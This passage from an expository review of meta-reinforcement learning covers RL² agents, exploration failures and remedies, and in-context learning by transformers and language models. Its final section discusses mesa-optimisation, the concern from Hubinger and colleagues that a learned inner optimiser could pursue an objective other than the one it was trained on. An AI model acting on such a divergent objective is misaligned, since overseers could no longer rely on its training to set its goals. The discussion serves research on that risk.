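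This may be why consistency made no visible difference in Meta-World, where MAML had only ten episodes to adapt. With so few attempts, a good prior matters more than a guarantee about the long run. The objection to RL² is therefore strongest for agents that have a lot of time in an unfamiliar environment and can tolerate many failures.

Researchers can also resume training the weights of an agent that gets stuck. Stooke and colleagues trained their XLand agent further on single new tasks for 100 million steps (about 30 minutes of computing). Its scores rose sharply, while agents trained from scratch often failed completely. Further training partly makes up for the missing guarantee, but 100 million steps equal about 110,000 two-minute episodes, and the learning no longer happens in the activations.

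### Can training produce a more general learner?

Louis Kirsch has tried to meta-learn general learning algorithms. In the doctoral thesis *Automating AI Research*, Kirsch (2025) distinguishes few-shot learners, which are fast on tasks like those in training, from general-purpose learners, which work on very different tasks, as human-designed algorithms do. Kirsch places methods on a scale by how much structure the designer builds in. RL² is at the end with the least structure, since almost everything in its inner algorithm comes from the training tasks. Methods at the other end learn only a part, such as the objective, and leave the rest to gradient descent.

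One way to improve generalisation is to build symmetry into the network. An RL² network has separate weights for each input and each action, so what it learns about exploring with one action need not carry over to another, and it can't accept additional actions. Gradient descent applies the same rule to every action. Kirsch's method SymLA imitates this by reusing one small set of weights many times, while still learning in its activations. Kirsch tested it with inputs and actions that had not occurred in training, and found that the symmetry improved generalisation. Such tests go beyond the usual framework, in which, as Hoppmann and Scholz note, all tasks generally share the same observation space.

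Symmetry also has a drawback, which Wang and colleagues' eleven-armed bandit illustrates. Their agent learned that the last arm always reveals which arm is best. A learner that treats all arms alike can't single out the informative arm at the start of a task, so it would pull that arm first only one time in eleven. But it would perform just as well if the informative arm moved to another position, whereas the RL² agent's habit would fail.

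The other approach keeps the network unstructured and relies on a wide variety of tasks. Kirsch reports that transformers progress in distinct stages, first memorising the training tasks, then learning to identify which kind of task they face, and finally learning to learn more generally. Memory capacity was crucial for this, more so than one might expect from the number of weights alone. These transitions appeared in experiments outside reinforcement learning, and Kirsch then explored how to apply the findings to agents that learn from reward.

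These stages may explain the gap between Meta-World and XLand. A network can store a separate solution for each of 45 tasks and recognise which one applies, but this doesn't help with a lever it has never seen. Storing separate solutions for 25 billion tasks is impractical, so training favours a procedure that works for many. AdA's improvement with a larger pool fits this account. But its 1,000 test tasks came from the training distribution, so the improvement could also mean that the larger pool covered that distribution better. Separating the two explanations would require enlarging the pool and then testing the agents on kinds of task that no pool contained.

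## Why does training sometimes fail to produce a good learner?

An RL² agent can fall well short of the best possible learner even on tasks from its own training distribution. In the hardest of Duan and colleagues' bandit tests, with 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² earned an average reward of 438.9, while the Gittins index earned 463.7. Choosing arms at random earned 249.6, so RL² achieved about 88 per cent of the index's gain over chance.

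Either the network could not carry out a better algorithm, or training had failed to find one. To tell which, Duan and colleagues recorded which arms the Gittins index selected and trained the same kind of network to choose the same arms. This network did as well as the index on new bandits, so suitable weights exist, and gradient descent can find them if it is given the right action at every step. They concluded that the outer reinforcement-learning algorithm was the bottleneck.

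Part of the failure may come from the objective rather than from the search for good weights. The discount factor of 0.99 gives late rewards little weight, so an agent that maximised this objective would have less reason to search patiently among 50 arms. The imitating network was trained without a discount factor, so the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

### Different results from the same method

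Training runs that differ only in their random starting points can produce very different agents. Wang and colleagues trained agents on a version of Harlow's task, which uses pairs of unfamiliar pictures. With the best settings they found, 26 per cent of runs reached the best possible performance with one LSTM layer and 43 per cent with two.

Both networks can represent the solution, since each succeeded in some runs, but the second layer makes training more likely to find it. At those rates, the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds is about 78 per cent with one layer and 94 per cent with two. Duan and colleagues' maze results also varied greatly with the starting weights. The path lengths they reported come from their best run, so those figures show what the method can produce but not how reliably it does so.

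### The circular problem of exploration

Early in training, an agent can't make good use of information, so gathering it brings no extra reward. But the agent can't practise using information it hasn't gathered. Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (2020).

They illustrate it with a bandit in which the agent takes one action to explore and then one to earn a reward. Only one exploratory action reveals the task, and each task has a single rewarding action. With eight tasks and eight actions, an agent that has not yet learned what the eight signals mean will choose the rewarding action one time in eight, whether or not it has seen a signal. The informative action therefore has no advantage until the agent has learned to read the signals.

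The informative action can even look worse than the others. In a simple version of RL² that keeps a table of estimated values, the estimates that follow this action start low and improve slowly, because the agent has to learn the right response to each signal separately. If the agent takes the action that looks best 90 per cent of the time and a random one otherwise, it will choose the informative action only about once in 80 trials.

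Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, describe tasks where training teaches the agent not to explore. In these tasks, exploring lowers immediate reward, and it raises total reward only if the agent then uses the results reliably. One example is a bandit whose first arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The other arms give 0 on average, but the best of them usually gives more than 0.5.

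Suppose the agent has 100 pulls and finds an arm that gives 1.5 after ten exploratory pulls. It chooses that arm on a fraction q of the remaining 90 pulls and otherwise chooses among arms that give about 0, so its total is about 135q. Pulling only the safe arm would give 50, so exploring is better only if q is above 0.37. An untrained agent is unlikely to be that consistent.

During training, an agent can learn to pull the first arm without using memory, and doing so raises its reward immediately. Returning to whichever arm gave the most reward is a better strategy, but it requires the agent to remember its results. As the agent learns to prefer the first arm, it has fewer chances to learn the better strategy.

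In four of Norman and Clune's five RL² runs, the trained agent pulled only the safe arm and collected exactly 50 in reward. The agent from the fifth run collected about 80. When the researchers reduced the safe arm's reward to 0, RL² learned to explore and scored well, so adding reward to that arm had made the trained agents worse.

The same calculation helps explain why Wang and colleagues' agent learned to give up immediate reward for information in the eleven-armed bandit. The informative pull lowers expected reward by 0.85, but each later pull that uses the information earns 3.6 more than a random choice among the ordinary arms. Exploring is worthwhile if the agent uses the information on just 6 per cent of its four remaining pulls, or 10 per cent with the discount factor of 0.8. An agent can reach that level almost by chance. Success is still not assured on such tasks, since RL² had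 trouble with the similar oracle bandit.

### Removing the cost of exploration

One remedy, which Beck and colleagues describe in a general form, is to leave the first K episodes of each trial out of the objective. The network still receives the rewards from those episodes as inputs, but they don't count in the weight updates. Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018) call their version E-RL² in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*.

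One test of E-RL² used Krazy World, a grid with eight types of tile, including goals, ice, and squares that kill the agent. The tiles' colours and the effects of the agent's actions can change between tasks. RL² agents usually found one goal and stopped exploring. E-RL² reached the highest final score of the four methods tested, though its results varied the most early in training. E-RL² also solved many mazes of 20 by 20 squares, while RL² solved them only sporadically.

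*A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes a drawback, which is that ignoring the early rewards leaves training with a sparser signal.

E-RL² also doesn't solve the circular problem, because exploration still earns credit only through later exploitation. Liu and colleagues tested it on a simulated 3D task in which a sign behind a barrier shows one of three colours. The agent gets a reward of 1 for collecting the object of that colour and −1 for collecting a wrong one. Guessing loses a third of a point on average, so an agent that doesn't read the sign does best to avoid the objects. Agents trained with E-RL² never learned to read the sign and stayed away from the objects.

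### Training exploration separately

Liu and colleagues' own method, DREAM, breaks the circle by telling part of the agent which task it faces during training. Each training task has an identifying number, and the system learns two policies:

- An encoder turns the task's number into a code z, and an exploitation policy learns to earn reward with z as an input. A penalty on the amount of information in z removes details that don't help, such as the colour of the walls.
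- An exploration policy learns to behave so that a decoder can work out z from what happens. Its reward at each step is the improvement in the decoder's prediction.

If τₜ is the agent's history up to step t, q the decoder's probability and c a small charge for each step, the exploration reward is

log q(z | τₜ₊₁) − log q(z | τₜ) − c.

On a new task, the exploration policy acts first, the decoder estimates z, and the exploitation policy uses the estimate. During training, the exploitation policy can improve before the exploration policy works, and the exploration policy receives credit for informative actions before the exploitation policy performs well.

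DREAM was the only method tested that learned to read the sign. In a cooking task, where the agent had to find out which ingredient each fridge contained, it earned 3.8 times as much reward as E-RL². The results are averages over three training runs. Liu and colleagues also proved that, in a general version of their simple bandit, DREAM needs fewer samples than table-based RL² by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the exploration episode. The proof doesn't cover neural networks.

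DREAM requires task numbers during training, though these are easy to supply when the designer creates the training tasks. Like E-RL², it also doesn't count the rewards from the exploration episode.

Norman and Clune's First-Explore doesn't need task numbers. Its exploit policy learns from episodes that match or beat the best return so far in the same task. Its explore policy learns from episodes after which the exploit policy does better than before. The researchers combine the two policies only after training. They try different numbers of exploration episodes and keep the number that gives the highest total reward, including losses from exploration.

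Besides the bandit, they tested two kinds of environment:

- **Treasure rooms.** The agent moves blindly around a grid with hidden rewards between −4 and 2. Only a third of these are positive, so a find must be worth more than three return visits to justify the search.
- **Ray mazes.** The agent sees three possible goals, each with a 30 per cent chance of giving 1 and otherwise giving −1. It can learn which are good only by visiting them.

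| Average total reward | Bandit | Treasure rooms | Ray mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-Explore | 127.7 | 2.0 | 0.47 |
| RL² | 56.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| VariBAD | – | 0.2 | 0 |
| HyperX | – | −0.2 | 0.07 |
| Thompson sampling | 123.3 | – | – |
| Random choice | 5.2 | −5.5 | −0.23 |

In the ray mazes, every RL² agent learned to turn on the spot and never approach a goal. HyperX, which adds a temporary bonus for visiting new states, did little better. Such a bonus helps an agent that rarely finds rewards, but these agents had learned that exploring loses reward.

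First-Explore also outperformed the other methods in versions of the bandit and the treasure rooms where exploring didn't reduce reward, so its transformer and training procedure may account for part of its lead. Its explore policy looks only one exploitation episode ahead, so it may miss a sequence of steps that becomes useful later. The policy also ignores negative rewards, which Norman and Clune warn could be dangerous for a robot trying out recipes in a real kitchen.

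### Giving the policy an explicit belief

*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) addresses another part of the problem, learning what to remember. A recurrent encoder turns the agent's history into a probability distribution over a short task code m, and a decoder uses m to predict the states and rewards of the whole trial, including future steps. The policy receives the current state and the distribution, so it has access to the estimate's uncertainty. Hoppmann and Scholz describe this as RL² with task uncertainty added.

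The encoder can learn from prediction errors at every step, even if the policy gets no reward. The researchers found that, as with Kuo and colleagues' predictive agent, they usually didn't need to train the memory on reward as well.

In a 5-by-5 grid with a hidden goal, VariBAD searched the cells systematically and came close to Bayes-optimal behaviour. From the third episode on, it performed as well as an agent that knew where the goal was. The Bayes-optimal agent reached that level in the second episode, and a version of Thompson sampling reached it in the sixth. On simulated robots that had to run in an unknown direction or at an unknown speed, only VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode. RL² learned more slowly and less stably than VariBAD, and scored lower on one of the running tasks.

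But even with a good belief, exploration doesn't increase reward until the policy can use that belief. VariBAD still trains its policy on total reward, and in the treasure rooms and ray mazes it failed in the same way as RL². Norman and Clune also couldn't get it to perform well on their bandit, even with the safe arm's reward set to 0. They suspect the large, continuous range of possible tasks was the cause.

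### When a fixed habit is the best policy

An agent that doesn't explore may still have learned the best policy. In the two-pull problem, for example, the best policy never tries the unknown arm if the known arm's average reward is above 5/9. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) studied when it is best not to explore, using a two-armed bandit in which one arm always gives 0. The other arm's average reward μ varies between tasks around a mean of −1 with standard deviation σₚ, and individual rewards vary around μ with standard deviation σₗ.

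The best strategy is to try the uncertain arm n times and then settle on whichever arm looks better. With T pulls in total, the best n maximises

−n + E[ (T − n) μ p(μ̂ > 0) ],

where μ̂ is the agent's estimate of μ after n pulls. The first term is the average cost of exploring, and the second is the expected reward from then on.

Without noise, one pull reveals μ. If σₚ is 1, the uncertain arm is better than 0 in 16 per cent of tasks, and with 100 pulls one exploratory pull gains about 7.2 on average. If σₚ is 0.5, the arm is better in only 2 per cent of tasks, and the same pull loses about 0.6 on average. Exploring is then worthwhile only in tasks of at least 237 pulls, compared with 14 when σₚ is 1. Noise makes exploring less worthwhile because the agent needs more pulls and may still pick the wrong arm.

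A fixed habit can be best when tasks vary little, when they are short, or when gathering information means giving up too much reward. Even important differences between tasks may not be worth learning about if the agent would have too little time left to use what it learned.

Lange and Sprekeler trained RL² agents across a range of values for σₚ, σₗ and T. The agents explored where the theory favoured it and otherwise always chose the safe arm. The boundary between these two behaviours shifted with task length, as predicted. When an agent had learned to explore, its hidden state settled into one of two patterns depending on which arm was better, whereas the hidden state of an agent that always chose the safe arm settled into the same pattern either way.

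Of 1,000 networks trained on a task just inside the region where exploring is best, some never tried the uncertain arm, while others explored and learned. When the task was further from the region's boundary, all 1,000 behaved alike. Near the boundary, exploring and not exploring earn almost the same reward, so training can settle on either, depending on the starting weights.

A network on the wrong side of that boundary loses little reward. Norman and Clune's RL² agents lost far more, mostly collecting a reward of 50 on a bandit where another method collected 128. A lack of exploration is therefore not enough to diagnose a training failure without an estimate of the reward a good explorer would collect.

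An agent that has picked up a habit suited to short tasks won't start learning if it later gets more time, so the designer has to train it on longer tasks.

### Memory and credit over long trials

Longer tasks give an agent more time to benefit from exploration, but they make training harder because the outer algorithm has to connect an early action with rewards that may come hundreds of steps later. Suppose the pulls' rewards are independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The total reward then has a standard deviation of about 1.6 over 10 pulls and 11 over 500. If an early action adds 1 to the total, reducing the random error in its estimated benefit to 1 takes about five trials with the action and five without in the short task, and about 250 of each in the long one. A baseline reduces this noise only if it predicts later rewards accurately, and the system has to learn those predictions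 too.

The gradient may not reach the relevant step. In Wang and colleagues' picture task, an agent could spend up to 3,600 steps on one pair of pictures, but training passed the gradient back through only 100. An expert agent finishes a round in 20 to 30 steps, but an untrained one may wander for much longer between a reward and its next choice. If that gap exceeds 100 steps, the gradient can't link the two. This may be one reason so many runs failed, though the researchers didn't test it.

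Memory is another limit, and Duan and colleagues expected that very long tasks might need a better design than their recurrent network. A transformer doesn't have to compress the past into one hidden state, but attention over the full history of E episodes of T steps takes computation proportional to E²T². For 10 episodes of 300 steps, that is 9 million comparisons between steps.

METTA, Najar and colleagues' method from the Meta-World tests, avoids most of this computation. The gradient steps in its memory take the same amount of computation however long the episode has lasted, and the memory resets in each episode. To use earlier episodes, the agent looks up their summaries rather than the individual steps, which reduces the computation to the order of E²T, or 30,000 in the same example.

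The researchers tested it in mazes where only the goal gives a reward, and compared it with two transformer agents after 1.5 million steps of training.

| | METTA | TrMRL | ECET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the maze visited | 45% | 33% | 25% |
| Overlap between consecutive episodes (1 = identical) | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Steps until success or the time limit | 195 | 373 | 427 |

METTA needed about half as many steps as the better of the two transformers. TrMRL explored the same areas in every episode, apparently without learning from its earlier searches. When Najar and colleagues switched off the gradient steps in METTA's memory, its success in test mazes fell sharply, so the memory accounts for much of the gain. But as in Meta-World, the other methods ran with their default settings, and the transformers might have done better with tuning or longer training.

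These mazes also contain no penalties, so an agent whose search fails loses only time. METTA's outer algorithm still trains a single policy on the reward of whole trials, as RL² does. A better memory helps such an agent remember what it finds, but there is no evidence yet that it would make the agent explore in tasks where exploring loses reward at first.

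## Do transformers and language models learn from reward in context?

RL² has trouble with exploration because the outer algorithm has to discover how to explore by trial and error. Other kinds of training avoid this problem by giving the network something to imitate. The resulting networks can also improve at a new task from the rewards they receive while their weights stay frozen. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning, whatever the training method. A transformer's context is the record of earlier inputs that it can look up at each step.

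Algorithm Distillation and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer are the two best-known methods based on imitation. Language models are a separate case because their pretraining involves no tasks or rewards.

| Training method | What the training favours | Where exploration can come from |
|---|---|---|
| RL² | actions that raise the total reward of a trial | exploration that raises later reward |
| Algorithm Distillation | correct predictions of a learning algorithm's next action | the algorithm that the network copies |
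| Decision-Pretrained Transformer | correct predictions of the best action, given some data about the task | random draws among actions that might be best |
| Language-model training | correct predictions of the next piece of text | examples of trial and error in the text |

Only the RL² objective gives an exploratory action credit for the reward it makes possible later.

### Copying a learning process

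Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm on many separate tasks. They saved everything each agent observed, did and received while it was learning. They then trained a transformer to predict each action in these records, using the loss

−Σₜ log P(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ; θ),

where oₜ is the current observation and hₜ₋₁ is the history of earlier observations, actions and rewards.

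The agents in these records improve over time, so to predict an action, the network has to infer from the history how good the agent has become and what a slightly better policy would do next. When the trained network acts in a new task, its own results fill the context, and each improvement can lead to another.

The context has to be long enough to contain such progress. Laskin and colleagues found that the network needed a context of two to four episodes to learn a nearly optimal procedure. When they trained a network on records of experts that had already finished learning, it failed to explore or improve in most environments.

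One test environment was a dark room of 9 by 9 squares with an invisible goal. In another version, the agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. This second version has 6,561 possible tasks, and training covered fewer than 2,000 of them. Algorithm Distillation matched the final performance of RL² in the dark rooms and came within 13 per cent of it in a 3D water maze. RL² had trained in the environments for a billion steps, whereas Algorithm Distillation had learned only from saved records.

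The network can also learn faster than the algorithm it imitates. In the dark rooms, the original algorithm pooled the experience of 100 agents working in parallel, so each agent's record showed progress that drew on far more experience than its own. Laskin and colleagues got a similar effect with a single agent by keeping only every tenth episode of its record. This made the progress between consecutive recorded episodes about ten times as large, and the network learned to improve faster.

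The choice of training objective affected generalisation on a ten-armed bandit. In training, the odd-numbered arms had the better rewards 95 per cent of the time, and in the test the even-numbered arms did. RL² and a network trained to copy UCB both learned well on the training distribution. On the reversed bandits, RL² failed, while the other network did nearly as well as UCB.

We would expect this from the objectives. Favouring odd-numbered arms raises reward in training, so an RL² network should learn to do it. UCB treats all arms alike and bases its next pull only on the results so far, so a perfect copy of it would behave the same way whichever arms were better in training. But it would also ignore the pattern when the pattern is useful.

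### Predicting the best action

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained the Decision-Pretrained Transformer to predict the best action in a given state, using some actions and rewards from the same task as context. It was trained on these best actions rather than on records of an agent learning. The context data could come from random play, and the loss did not encourage exploration.

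On new five-armed bandits, the trained network explored about as effectively as UCB and Thompson sampling over 500 pulls. When it has little data, the network assigns probability to several arms. If the agent samples its actions from these probabilities, it tries several arms, and the results make the network's next prediction more certain.

Lee and colleagues prove that a network behaves like Thompson sampling if it fits its training distribution exactly. For tasks with several states, their proof requires a small change to the training. Ortega and colleagues had earlier argued that networks that predict informed experts behave like Thompson sampling.

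Because the correct answers come from outside the data, the network can outperform the algorithm that collected it. In one experiment, the rewards of all the arms depended on a few shared quantities. The data came from a version of Thompson sampling that ignored this structure. The trained network had much lower regret than that algorithm and nearly matched one designed to use the structure.

Lee and colleagues also tested their network in a dark room of 10 by 10 squares, with 20 goals it had not seen in training. Given data from random play that had earned an average reward of 1.1, the network earned 61.5. When it had to explore for itself, it solved the tasks faster than Algorithm Distillation and reached a higher final reward than RL². The comparison with RL² is uneven because RL² had only four episodes to adapt, while the others had up to 40.

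The method needs the best action for every training task, which may be hard to obtain. Lee and colleagues found that they could instead train an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent on each of the 80 training goals and use those agents' actions. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) treats the method as a special case of a general scheme in which one algorithm collects the data and an expert algorithm supplies the actions to imitate.

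Neither form of imitation credits an action for the information it reveals. In the eleven-armed bandit, the informative arm is never the correct answer, so a perfectly trained Decision-Pretrained Transformer would never pull it, and a perfect copy of UCB would not prioritize it.

Imitation can outperform RL² when RL² training gets stuck. For example, on Norman and Clune's bandit with a safe arm, a network that imitated Thompson sampling well would do much better than RL² did.

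### How a transformer layer can update a value estimate

We can expect a network trained to copy UCB to compute something like UCB, but it is less obvious what a network computes when its training objective measures only its results. *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Blaser and colleagues, 2024) studies this in a simpler setting, where the network estimates the value of states under a fixed policy and chooses no actions.

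The standard method for this is temporal-difference (TD) learning, which uses the same prediction error δ as the dopamine models. Suppose a list of numbers φ(s) describes each state, and the estimated value is V(s) = w · φ(s). One update over n recorded steps is

w ← w + (α/n) Σⱼ δⱼ φ(sⱼ),

δⱼ = rⱼ₊₁ + γ w · φ(sⱼ₊₁) − w · φ(sⱼ).

Wang, Blaser and colleagues proved that a single transformer layer with suitable weights can carry out exactly this update. The network receives a table in which each recorded step has a column containing descriptions of the state and the next state, and the reward. A final column describes the state whose value the network should estimate. The attention mechanism compares the columns and adds information from one to another according to how well they match. The bottom entry of each step's column starts as the reward, and after each layer it equals that step's current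 error δ. The list w never appears explicitly, but the entries change as they would if the network were updating it.

For example, suppose the record contains two steps. The first leads from state A to state B with no reward, and the second leads from B to the end with a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, the correct values are 0.9 for A and 1 for B. If both estimates start at 0 and α = 1, three layers produce these numbers:

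| Layer | Error at A | Error at B | New estimate for A | New estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.875 |

Each estimate changes by half its error, because the update averages over two steps. The estimate for A starts to rise only in the second layer, after the estimate for B has risen. The number of layers therefore limits how far information about a reward can travel.

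The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. To test this, the researchers trained a three-layer network on 4,000 randomly generated chains of states, adjusting its weights only to improve its value estimates. The learned weights, averaged over 30 runs, closely matched the ones in the proof. They did not match when every task had the same transition probabilities or the same descriptions of states. For a one-layer network, the researchers also proved that training stays within a family of weights of this kind after reaching it, but they did not prove that training reaches it.

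This evidence is more direct than decoding because the researchers could read the algorithm from the weights. However, the network's design allowed few other algorithms. Its input was already arranged in pairs of successive states, and the network used linear attention, which omits the softmax function that ordinary transformers use to turn matches into proportions.

### What the 2026 proofs add

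*Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to softmax attention. With suitable weights, each layer performs a TD update in which recorded steps count more if their states resemble the state being evaluated. The error shrinks with each layer, down to a limit set by the amount of data. The proof requires nearly all of each state's attention to go to records of that same state (more than 95 per cent if γ is 0.9).

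They also proved that these weights reach the lowest possible training loss in the limit of long records and many layers. Other weights may do equally well, and the proof does not show that gradient descent reaches these ones. In small experiments, though, trained networks came to resemble the construction.

Language models often write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*, showed that a single layer can use such steps to repeat the TD update. The layer appends each new estimate of w to its input before computing the next, so it could produce every row of the table above in order.

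More steps reduce the error only to a level set by the length of the record, because further computation can't replace missing data. Here, too, the proof about training concerns the lowest loss, not how training reaches it. Networks trained with 16 steps per task developed nearly the predicted weights. But their chains of thought were lists of numbers, so the result does not show that a language model's written reasoning works this way.

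Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, moved from estimating values to choosing actions. They constructed one layer that carries out SARSA, a form of TD learning that estimates the value of each action, and another that carries out actor-critic updates. They also proved that training converges to weights that implement these updates if it starts close enough to them and the tasks are varied enough.

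On 100 new random MDPs, the trained networks improved their policies almost exactly as the original algorithms did. However, Liang and Lai had trained the networks to reproduce those algorithms' updates, so the networks were imitating them. Versions with a single softmax attention head matched the original algorithms less closely. The actor-critic network also needed an input containing part of the gradient calculation to recover the exact update.

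*One for All* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a related construction that uses one set of weights to estimate values in several kinds of Meta-World task. These are again values for a fixed policy, and all the estimates are off by a constant.

None of these four papers analyses a network that learned to choose actions from reward alone, as RL² agents do. The proofs make it plausible that transformer-based RL² agents run TD learning internally, but they do not show that training leads them to do so.

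### Language models without extra training

A language model trained only to predict text isn't trained to earn reward. It may still learn to respond to rewards, because text contains many accounts of people trying something, seeing the result and trying again.

*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) summarises a series of bandit studies from 2024 and 2025 in which language models often needed artificial help to explore and still did worse than bandit algorithms. Today's models are much more capable, so these findings may be out of date.

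Song and colleagues tested whether a model's answers improve when its prompt contains rewards. After each answer, a program adds the answer and a numerical score, labelled "Reward", to the prompt and asks the model to try again. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 100 problems from the Game of 24, in which the player combines four given numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Other tests covered creative writing, simulated science experiments and competition mathematics.

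Answers improved as the record of attempts grew. The method also outperformed Self-Refine and Reflexion, in which the model comments on its earlier answers. Performance dropped when the researchers removed the rewards or shortened the record. As in the 2016 bandit experiment without the reward input, this drop indicates that the model used the rewards.

Song and colleagues call their set of checks a "duck test" because they look for behaviour typical of reinforcement learning. The checks do not identify the algorithm, since a model that tries new answers until one scores highly, and then repeats it, would also improve and depend on the rewards. In one version of the method, the researchers supplied the plan for exploring, with prompts that alternately told the model to try something new and to build on its best answers. In another version, the model decided which to do.

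In the Game of 24 and the writing task, the model also produced its own rewards, which added no outside information. Any improvement there relies on the model being better at judging answers than at writing them.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024), Demircan, Saanum and colleagues studied how Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, solves three simple reinforcement-learning tasks in context. They analysed its activations with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time.

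Some features closely matched TD errors, although the model had only learned to predict text. Demircan and colleagues also changed these features directly, which affected the model's later TD errors and its estimates of each action's value. This is stronger evidence than decoding alone that this model computes something similar to TD learning on simple tasks, but it does not show that language models do so on longer, less structured tasks.

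### Training language agents over several attempts

Researchers can also explicitly train a language model to use several attempts. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) applies ideas from meta-reinforcement learning to a model's reasoning about a single problem, such as one in mathematics. Training rewards the model if its output contains a correct solution. The model may try several approaches in one answer, but it sees no reward in its context as it works, so it has to judge its own progress.

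*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a set-up closer to RL². Its method, LaMer, gives an agent up to three attempts at the same task. After a failed attempt, the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong. Its next attempt starts with the earlier attempts and reflections in the context, where they take the place of RL²'s hidden state.

The training objective credits each attempt with its own reward plus the rewards of later attempts, which are multiplied by 0.6 for each attempt further on. If the agent fails the first attempt and succeeds on the second for a reward of 1, its actions in the first attempt get a credit of 0.6, leaving aside any discounting within an attempt. If it succeeds only on the third, they get 0.36. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats each attempt separately and would give those actions no credit. The reflection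 also gets credit for the reward of the attempt that follows it.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on tasks that included Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), MineSweeper and a simulated web shop. For comparison, they also tested the model untrained and trained with several ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on the first attempt and within three attempts for some of these comparisons.

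| Method | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Web shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 6.8 → 12.9 | 4.5 → 8.6 | 1.4 → 2.3 |
| No training, with written reflections (Reflexion) | 6.4 → 12.1 | 5.5 → 9.8 | 2.7 → 3.5 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (RLOO) | 13.5 → 18.8 | 48.8 → 51.6 | 67.6 → 69.1 |

Written reflections hardly helped the untrained model, so having its failures in context is apparently not enough for a model of this size to learn much from them.

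Ordinary training greatly improved the agent's first attempt at MineSweeper and the web shop, but further attempts added little. In MineSweeper, the agent solved 48.8 per cent of boards on the first attempt and 51.6 per cent within three. If all boards were equally hard and each attempt were independent, it would have solved 87 per cent within three. Some boards are harder than others, so the expected figure should be lower, but the small gain suggests that the agent often repeated its mistakes. Jiang and colleagues also found that ordinary training made the agent's play less varied, while LaMer kept more of the original model's variety.

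LaMer outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning by 11 percentage points on Sokoban, 14 on MineSweeper and 19 on the web shop. Both methods used 24 attempts per task for each update, so LaMer's advantage did not simply come from more attempts per update. LaMer also gained more from additional attempts, as expected from its objective.

Jiang and colleagues report that LaMer also did better than ordinary training on harder versions of its tasks and on tasks unlike those in training. But this advantage could come from better first attempts rather than from learning between attempts, so the evidence that language agents improve on later attempts is stronger for the kinds of task they trained on than for new ones.

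## Is the inner algorithm a learned optimiser?

Training gives an RL² agent a procedure for earning more reward as it gains experience. AI safety researchers have asked whether this procedure is an optimiser, because a learned optimiser might optimise for something other than the reward used to train it.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the terms for this discussion. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, policies or plans for those that score well on an objective, which the system must represent explicitly. Gradient descent counts, because it searches through possible weights for ones with a low error. A program that compares plans before acting also counts. A bottle cap doesn't, because although it keeps water in the bottle, its designer did the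 search for a shape that would.

A base optimiser is the algorithm that searches for a good model during training. If the model it finds is also an optimiser, that model is called a mesa-optimiser (Hubinger and colleagues take "mesa" as the opposite of "meta"). In RL², the outer algorithm is clearly a base optimiser, but whether the inner algorithm is also an optimiser remains an open question. The answer depends on what the network computes, which can't be determined from high reward.

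Hubinger and colleagues do not settle the question either. They describe the work of Duan and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues as closer to producing mesa-optimisers than any other research of the time, but they only report the two groups' claim that the networks run their own learning procedure. They make a stronger claim in a footnote, where they cite Duan and colleagues as evidence that recurrent networks can learn optimisation algorithms. They expect mesa-optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and warn that identifying one would be hard because networks are difficult to interpret and "optimiser" has no precise general definition.

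### Reasons to expect an optimiser

The best argument for counting RL² agents as optimisers is an analogy with gradient descent. Hubinger and colleagues count gradient descent as search, even though it adjusts a single set of weights without listing and comparing candidates. An RL² agent also has one policy at a time, which depends on its hidden state. Each reward changes that state, usually shifting the agent towards a policy that earns more. So if gradient descent counts as search, the inner algorithm seems to count as a search through policies.

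The analogy between hidden-state updates and gradient descent is imperfect. Gradient descent computes each step from its error function, so a different function would produce different steps. A hidden state might instead change in a fixed way after a win on the left, without the network computing an objective for that change to improve.

Hubinger and colleagues also argue that varied tasks favour mesa-optimisers. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Suppose the base optimiser has P bits to spend on N kinds of task that need entirely different policies. It can tune the model for each kind of task separately, or spend f(x) bits on finding a model that contributes x bits of its own in every task. Each task then gets a total of

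(P − f(x)) / N + x.

An example with P = 1,000 and an illustrative f(x) = 10x² shows the effect of N. With N = 20 kinds of task, the best x is 1, a small part of the 50.5-bit total. With N = 200, the best x is 10, and the whole budget goes into the model's own optimisation. RL² training relies on varied tasks, so the argument seems to apply to it.

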